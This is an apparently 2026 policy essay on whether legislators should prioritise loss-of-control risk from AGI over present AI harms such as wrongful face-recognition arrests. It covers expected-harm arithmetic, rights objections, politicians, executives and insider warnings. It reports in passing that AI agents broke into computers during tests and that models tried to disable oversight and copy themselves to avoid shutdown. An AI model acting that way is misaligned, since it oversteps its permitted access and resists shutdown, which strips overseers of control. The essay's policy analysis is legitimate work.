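Models of this generation can presumably explain why it is wrong to break into a company's computers, yet some did it anyway. This suggests that a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the middle of a long task. However, none of the agents is known to have sought power for its own sake or tried to disempower anyone; they were working to finish an assignment. The incidents support the claim that agents sometimes take what they need without permission, but do little to weaken Thorstad's objection to the catastrophic version of that claim.

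The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. He writes that all this has now happened, and accuses sceptics of inventing a new test each time AI passes the old one. That complaint is fair against anyone who named those tests, but it does not apply to Thorstad, who asks for something else.

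The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control.

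Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the risk of misuse with a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Making a weapon takes much more than designing a molecule on a computer, though AI could speed up other parts of the work too. Because this system was nowhere near AGI, misuse is a weaker reason than loss of control for putting AGI ahead of current systems.

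Some critics go further and argue that every serious danger from AI comes from human recklessness and malice, so governments can address those failings without studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which failings matter may require studying the extreme scenarios.

### The harm could be vast and irreversible

Regulators usually learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and manufacturers change the design. Nobody could do this after human extinction, so people who fear it want lawmakers to act on much weaker evidence than usual.

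Price (2023) defends that attitude in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

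Price suggests a stricter standard, taken from commercial aviation, for a technology that could kill everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He offers this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, chose a different precedent in her 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. She compared fears of "God-like AI" with some people's fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and it helped physicists discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Omaar thinks it would have been misguided to halt physics research because some researcher might one day cause a global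 disaster.

Neither example settles much by itself, because Omaar picked a fear that came to nothing and Price picked one that came true. Comparing what the experts knew in each case is more useful. Physicists could answer the black-hole worry by pointing out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. The *Challenger* engineers knew the seals and had data on how they behaved in the cold. With AI there is no reassuring natural experiment and no finished system to inspect, and leading scientists disagree. Price argues that in such a case the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much more harm than wrongly worrying.

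Omaar's conclusion is closer to his than her comparison suggests. She told the senators that because policymakers can't tell which experts are right, they will need to contend with the potential risks of AGI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more thorough objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. Better methods come first, followed by products that use them. People and organisations then change how they work, which can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and routines around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If this is right, harm from AI will mostly come bit by bit, and people will have many chances to notice and correct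 it.

Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu took a similar view of the economy in the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. One of them said that the Industrial Revolution depended on changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived, as well as on more horsepower, and that very smart AI would likewise be "one part among very many".

This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth. It is weaker against worries about loss of control, because an agent can break into a computer before hospitals and factories adopt it. The intrusions of 2026, for example, happened during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ordinary security practice, such as limiting what each system can reach, can contain most such dangers. The Anthropic cases partly support this, since a correct network configuration would probably have prevented them, but one of the world's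 leading AI companies got that configuration wrong.

### Safeguards take years and have to come first

Supporters of the priority argument think that if legislatures wait until the danger is closer, it will be too late. Laws can take years to make. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it did not enter into force until August 2024. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed that July, warns that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. They wanted society to be able to gain time if it chose to.

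Building them could take long negotiations. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself because, in the words of one Treasury official quoted by Axios, "the Chinese won't pause". Such disagreement is a reason to start work early on any treaty, though it also makes the effort less likely to succeed.

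Some critics reply that people will have plenty of opportunities to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers, although he has since become more worried. Others point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until robots ran the whole economy.

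Swoboda and colleagues think these opportunities are worth much more before a superintelligence exists than after. Once it exists, it could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and persuade them to help it, so its dependence on humans might not restrain it for long. The earlier opportunities help only if someone uses them, and supporters of the priority argument are asking legislators to do so. Pinker's advice is close to what the Sanders–Casar bill would require.

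Lawmakers who act early may also guard against the wrong thing. The AI Act as first proposed had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that such mistakes are to be expected. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning protections such as better cybersecurity that are useful whichever threat arises.

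As a middle option, Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response plan. It would be cheap, and the case for it does not depend on AGI being near. But it would work only if AGI came slowly enough for someone to detect it, confirm it and carry out the plan. If Patel is right about how much progress AI research could compress into a single year, there might be little time for those steps.

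### Whether an hour on AGI prevents more harm

So far the argument shows at most that AGI deserves serious attention. To show that it deserves *more* attention than current systems, supporters have to compare the two, usually by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability.

In a country of 340 million people, an AGI policy that cuts the risk of everyone dying by a tenth would save an expected 340,000 lives if that risk is 1 percent (340 million × 0.01 × 0.1). Few measures on face recognition or hiring software could match that. If the risk is one in a million, the same policy would save an expected 34 lives, and a modest road-safety rule would do better. A measure on self-driving cars that was sure to save 1,000 lives would do better than the AGI policy whenever the risk was below about 1 in 34,000.

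The comparison therefore depends on the probability, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 1,321 answered a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. When researchers asked an audience at Harvard a similar question before a public event on the subject, the median was around 50 percent. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most, and AI had also advanced since the 2023 survey.

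Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the Grace survey, which invited about 20,000 researchers. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. About one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and they may be more or less worried than those who didn't.

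AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5 to 10 percent. This shows that the answers depend little on wording, but they may still be inaccurate. Forecasters can compare their benchmark predictions with the results a year later and improve the next ones, but no one can do this with a forecast of extinction.

Individual experts differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, say 20 percent and 10 to 20 percent respectively. They do not all mean the same thing by "doom", but that can hardly explain a ten-thousandfold difference. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent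 (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Axios quotes a remark that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", which is probably fair.

This is what the policy in the example would be worth on different estimates:

| Chance that everyone dies | Source of the figure | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | Mean answer, 2023 survey | 5.5 million |
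| 5% | Median answer, 2023 survey | 1.7 million |
| 1% | Illustration | 340,000 |
| 0.01% | LeCun's upper limit | 3,400 |
| 1 in a million | Illustration | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's aviation standard | 3.4 |

The top rows are somewhat too high, because the survey question also covered disempowerment that left people alive.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying uncertain steps. Someone might give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving soon, then a 10 percent chance that people lose control of it, then a 20 percent chance that this kills everyone. The product is 1 percent. A more sceptical person who makes each figure three times smaller gets about 1 in 2,700, even though the two disagree at each step by no more than sensible people often do.

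The assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth is just as uncertain and gets less scrutiny. If the risk is 1 percent but the policy reduces it by only a hundred-thousandth, the expected saving falls back to 34 lives. The saving could be negative if, for instance, a national ban moved research to a country with less careful developers. A legislator can estimate fairly well what a rule on police use of face recognition would do, but she would be guessing about the effects of most proposals on superintelligence.

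Price replies to the complaint about rough numbers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that a decision-maker who can't avoid a choice has to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution, however unlikely it was. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because many experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. It does apply to anyone who would still put AGI first if the probability were one in a million, for example by adding all the people who might live in future centuries to the 340 million.

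These replies support taking AGI seriously, but they don't show that it should come first, and Price doesn't claim that it should. He thinks separating short-term from long-term concerns is a mistake and wants one community to work on both.

### Harms that are also wrongs

Another objection to the comparison would remain even with better probability estimates. Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail after a false face match. In a calculation of expected harm, his time in jail is a small amount that a large enough expected harm elsewhere can outweigh. Critics can reply that the state wronged Richardson, and that a possible benefit to other people does not cancel a wrong.

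John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a greater good for others cannot make it right for some people to lose their freedom. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), described rights as "trumps" that individuals hold against society's collective goals. On this view, a government cannot excuse its tolerance of discriminatory policing by pointing to the lives it expects to save with a policy on superintelligence.

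Criminal courts already work partly in this way. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts them with emergency rooms. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price explains the difference by how much harm each kind of error does. A defender of rights would add that a wrongful conviction is worse than a crime the state fails to prevent, because the state itself inflicts it. Richardson's arrest is like a wrongful conviction in this respect, because police officers carried it out.

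The objection has limits. People killed by a runaway AI would lose their rights too, and governments have some duty to protect them. A senator does not discriminate against anyone by spending an afternoon on superintelligence. Many philosophers who believe in strong rights allow exceptions in extreme cases. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains one of the strictest theories of rights, left open whether a government might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Anyone who relies on that exception has to show that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify it, and nobody can measure that probability.

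Under the rights objection, legislators must stop the government's own agents from violating people's rights, whatever the expected totals are. They may still compare totals when deciding how to use the rest of their time, so the objection does not require them to ignore AGI.

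## Which legislators and executives are persuaded, and why

Politicians tend to reason about AGI from more familiar concerns, such as dangerous products or foreign rivals, and few defend their views by calculating expected harm. As a result, people who support the same bill often fear different things. President Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, but he also thinks superintelligence will determine which country prevails.

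### Fear of losing control

Sanders relies mainly on what the companies have admitted. He argues that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. Roll Call reported that on the day he unveiled his bill, he told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI might go next, and compared the possible result to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that he had written to AI companies in August about the recent break-ins by their models and about researchers' use of AI to create new viruses.

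This argument does not depend on when AGI will arrive, but it requires believing the companies about the danger, even though Sanders distrusts them on most other matters. Believing them is reasonable if their admissions hurt them, since people seldom invent evidence against themselves, but less so if, as Gebru thinks, talk of superintelligence helps sell the product.

Casar emphasizes the lack of regulation more. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he says that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He also objects that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

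Hawley also treats AI as a product. At a Senate hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026, he said that if a recklessly made agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). A court could apply that principle to an agent far less capable than a human.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put other concerns ahead of loss of control when they introduced their AI testing bill in 2025. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), quotes Hawley on national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal on infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on extinction risk from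 AI, still welcomed the bill as a step towards preventing "catastrophic and existential risks" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Both senators now speak more urgently about loss of control, but neither has said it should displace their other concerns.

Blumenthal's change of view is the easiest to follow. At a hearing in May 2023, he read out an old warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own biggest worry. At another hearing in September 2024, he said that machines as smart as people were "very far from science fiction", as quoted in Colson's *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously*. Two years later, he and Hawley wrote to congressional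 leaders that attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

Rep. Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, worries that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions. He wants developers to keep a working off switch and the government to be able to order its use, but he does not want a pause. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he said in August (Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He had already taken up present harms in 2022, when he sponsored a bill to restrict police use of face recognition.

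Some of Trump's allies share part of this fear. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, supported the president's June order on AI and cybersecurity. But he also urged the administration to plan for AI that can improve itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

### Fear that China gets there first

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." At Hawley's hearing eight days later, Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life." Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said there that the United States must not fall behind.

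Trump and Sanders both expect very advanced AI to change who holds power, but they disagree about whether its builders would hold any of that power. There is good reason to hurry if the country that builds superintelligence can direct it, since coming second could be a disaster, but if nobody can direct it, the country that builds it first loses too. Trump has said that winning the race would itself help to deal with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), but that is true only if the winner has time to use its lead for safety.

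Some invented numbers show what each side has to believe. Suppose that slowing down makes a Chinese victory 30 percentage points more likely and loss of control 10 points less likely. Slowing down is then worth it if

0.10 × (harm from loss of control) > 0.30 × (harm from a Chinese victory),

which means that loss of control has to be more than three times as bad. Someone who equates it with extinction will think it is far more than three times as bad. Scott might not, if he thinks a Chinese victory would destroy the American way of life.

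The 30 points depend on how far ahead the United States is. Trump says it leads "by a lot". If that is true, the country would give up fairly little by slowing down for a short time. The stronger argument for hurrying is that the lead is small. Chinese models that anyone can download were catching up quickly in summer 2026, and American officials were considering whether to restrict them.

None of this counts against an agreement that binds both countries. Sanders wants one, and said in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asks for a narrower agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

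It is unclear whether China would accept either. Trump wrote on 14 September that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, pointed out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. The day before Trump's post, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article calling AI the main battleground of technological competition. Much as Scott fears Chinese AI, Chen warned that foreign powers could use the technology to threaten social order, and he singled out the hacking abilities of models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

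In November 2023, however, China joined the United States, Britain and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a warning about AI in general, at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it listed unintended problems of control among the risks. It is not binding, and China gave up nothing by signing. But it shows that Beijing has been willing to discuss the danger with its rivals, so American politicians should not assume that China would refuse to talk.

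### Caution without a halt

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the kill-switch bill with Rep. Ted Lieu. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. He added that people must keep the ability to control what they build. When other members of Congress called for drastic action in September, he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

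Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supports the bill. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know someone can stop it. The comparison assumes that the brakes work, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter quoted in the same press release, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown. A legal duty to maintain an off switch would probably help against most malfunctions, but it offers less protection against the agents that Sanders fears most.

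Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies rather than the government to control the switch. He says he wants a narrow bill because anything broader would be "impossible" before the midterm elections and probably for some weeks after them (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejects Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, but wants the industry to write the first rules and Congress to make some of them binding. Tillis is retiring, which may make it easier for him to contradict the president.

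### Those who reject the warning

Trump rejected fears about AI most loudly. In six posts on 14 September, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of AI destroying the world to the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his links to Russia, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has great power over AI companies.

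Questioning motives is fair, but a company can have a selfish reason to give a true warning. The rest of what Trump wrote is about who should control the companies, not whether the companies can control their agents. His other statements were milder. The day before the posts, he said "we can put guardrails" while dismissing warnings about "things that won't happen". Two weeks later, he announced safety commitments from AI executives that he called "morally binding".

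House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the industry's warnings about extinction are overstated. He also thinks companies can deal with whatever risk there is, and should slow down if they want to. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But a company might want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Johnson recognizes this problem when the competitor is China, which is why he opposes a moratorium.

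Some Democrats are sceptical too. The senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender (2026) for *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. This is a sensible rule of thumb for someone who hears alarming claims every week, since most turn out to be wrong, but it would lead them to doubt this claim even if it were right. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" for staff to study the subject extensively when a committee could do it for them.

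### The heads of the companies

When Altman testified in May 2023, he agreed with Blumenthal that AI would affect jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, complained that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said that his industry could cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful models.

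Altman sounded calmer in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay. "The takeoff has started," he wrote, meaning the climb towards superintelligence, though he still listed control of such systems as a problem to solve. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI. Nine days after the model's release, Altman publicly agreed with a rival who wanted the industry to slow down.

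That rival was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He had said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. On 12 September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also fears a Chinese lead, and argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) for keeping advanced chips from China so that democracies would stay ahead. He holds both of the fears that divide Sanders from Trump, and he reconciles them by asking for a lead large enough that democracies could give up part of it for safety.

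Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also agreed with Amodei, though he has kept building frontier models. He signed the 2023 letter in favor of a six-month pause, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he saw a 20 percent chance of annihilation.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describes the danger in more measured terms. He told the BBC in February 2026 that the main threats were misuse by "bad actors" and losing control of increasingly powerful systems, and he asked for "smart regulation" and urgent research. He had said the previous year that these dangers worried him more than job losses.

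In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was more concerned with who would control superintelligence than with whether anyone could control it. He wrote that it was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. But the danger he stressed was that a few organisations would use superintelligence to automate all valuable work.

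Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the others, rejects the warnings. He said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" by spreading a "doomer narrative".

Industry executives who disagree about the risks of artificial general intelligence have access to much of the same information, so differences in knowledge alone do not easily explain why they disagree. This split also limits how much a legislator can learn from the fact that "the industry" is worried.

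### Warnings from insiders

Legislators who distrust company executives have sometimes been more willing to believe people who have left the companies. On 17 September 2024, four such people testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said AGI was plausible in as little as three years and could carry out cyberattacks or help create new biological weapons. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the public did not realise how seriously the leading companies took their goal of building AGI, and that many people inside them thought it could at worst lead to "literal human extinction".

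Hawley said he found them credible because they had seen the technology first-hand and did not have "quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture" that executives have.

The other two witnesses talked more about companies' current behavior. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, described gaps in company practices that could lead to harm, and David Harris, formerly of Meta, said that the two safety teams he had worked on no longer existed, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. Blumenthal took "don't trust big tech" as the lesson from all four witnesses.

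The best-known warning came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have received his shares, and that the post passed 150 million views.

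Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A senior Pentagon official publicly rejected the warning.

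Coxon gave up valuable shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he could still be wrong. People who choose to work at a company trying to build superintelligence probably thought it was feasible before they joined. Hubinger's percentage was not new either. As Nolan pointed out, AI researchers had already given similar figures in surveys.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Legislators should probably give this more weight than his percentage. An insider has little advantage in estimating the chance of extinction, but a company's head of alignment research is very well placed to know whether it has a plan.

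Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought the problem was "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, because even the industry wanted regulation.

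The order of events suggests that Coxon did not persuade the leading sponsors. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill a year earlier. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs on 23 July and cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. Sanders announced his ban five days before Coxon's post. The post did bring the subject to the attention of members who had said little about it, but it is less clear how long they stayed interested. A week later, according to several senators, Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch.

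The break-ins probably did more than the testimony to convince Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu that the problem was urgent, since all three refer to them directly. But without such warnings, a legislator might have taken the attack on Hugging Face for an ordinary security failure, and Coxon's post might have sounded like science fiction if no agent had escaped.

### Briefings, campaigns and paid advisers

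Members of Congress were already uneasy in the spring of 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April with company executives, academics and advocates. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that Congress would do nothing and that in ten years "the house is on fire". Several members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted because of its hacking abilities.

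Other members asked about sexual images made with a person's likeness, sensitive government data in chatbots and AI's energy use. Dave Min, a California Democrat, expected a "revolution" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on people in his district. Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, responded to worries like Crane's by saying, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he still wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. The roundtable covered both extinction and everyday harms, though discussing them is much easier than passing legislation.

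Private meetings are harder to assess because nobody has published a record of what attendees thought before and after them. Altman previewed OpenAI's coming models to administration officials and lawmakers in the summer, and the company said in September that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Sanders arranged a briefing with experts for his colleagues.

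Beall, whose group later endorsed Lieu's bill, spoke at the April roundtable. Other advocates press lawmakers publicly. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards. The signatories included groups founded to address extreme AI risks, such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They cited whistleblowers and the summer's incidents, so even if the letter persuaded a senator, it would be hard to tell how much was due to the campaign and how much to the evidence.

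Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay the salaries of AI fellows working in Congress and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would steer policy towards distant catastrophes. Such advisers could plausibly have a lot of influence, because most members know little about AI and rely on their staff. But the reporting established only who funded the fellows and where they worked. It did not show that any fellow had changed a legislator's position, and evidence of this remains thin.

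ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, briefed more than 70 British legislators between late 2024 and May 2025. Leticia García Martínez, who gave the briefings, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that very few of them were up to date on the subject. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, said that superintelligence would be the most dangerous technological development since nuclear weapons.

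The briefings came before the wave of support, and the campaign asked for a specific public commitment, so it probably persuaded some legislators, though how many is uncertain. Legislators who accept such a meeting may be unusually receptive, and ControlAI had no comparison group of similar members it had not briefed. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky for a member of the House of Lords than voting for a ban would be for a senator from a state with a large technology industry.

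### What voters think

Polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, have found that large majorities favour caution. In July 2023, 82 percent of respondents said the country should "go slowly and deliberately" with AI, and most expected AGI within five years, according to Colson, the institute's director. Three years later, Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited the institute's finding that 86 percent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support a guaranteed ability to shut AI down.

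These answers don't show that voters want Congress to put AGI first, because a person can want caution about AGI and still care much more about an electricity bill. Cappelletti reported that in a 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago, 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Johnson scheduled one AI-related bill before the election, and it dealt with data centres.

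Support for specific safeguards can also look firmer than it is. Few people would say they oppose an off switch, and they don't have to give up anything to say they support one.

Public worry alone does not seem to move Congress quickly. Three years after the 2023 poll, Congress had done little to restrain the industry. The midterm elections gave politicians a stronger reason to listen, and Sanders appears to believe that many voters want much tougher policy than Congress has offered.

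### Does extinction divide the parties less than bias?

Republicans who would not sponsor a bill about racial bias in software may be willing to sponsor one about AI escaping human control, which could help explain why AGI attracts attention in a divided Congress. Bill sponsorship gives some support to this idea. Republicans have sponsored bills on advanced AI with Democrats: Hawley with Blumenthal, Moran with Lieu, and Jay Obernolte with Lori Trahan. The lead sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies check automated decisions for bias and other harms, have all been Democrats.

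The parties also talk about bias differently. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, listed "algorithmic bias" first among the serious risks that state laws address. Trump's 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* treated efforts to promote diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias in AI. An advocate who describes a problem as racial bias therefore faces opposition from the White House.

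However, face recognition has sometimes united the parties when its critics described it as surveillance. In 2019 Jim Jordan, one of the most conservative Republicans in the House, joined Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman of the Oversight Committee, in calling for limits on the government's use of it. The partisan divide may therefore have more to do with the language of race than with the harm.

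The agreement on AGI has weakened as well. Most of the members who responded to Coxon's warning were Democrats, and within a week the Republican president called the danger a hoax, with support from his vice-president and the Speaker. Some Republican legislators still disagree with him, and the AI Policy Institute found that majorities of both parties' voters favour a guaranteed off switch. But the evidence that extinction is the less partisan issue consists mostly of a few bipartisan pairs of sponsors and some general polls. A proper comparison would ask the same legislators or voters about both problems in similar words.

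## Facial-recognition bias as the example of a present harm

Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests first among the dangers AI already poses, and the best-known of these arrests began with face recognition. The software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. But the harm also depends on the police, because a mistaken match leads to an arrest only if officers act on it.

### From a photograph to a match

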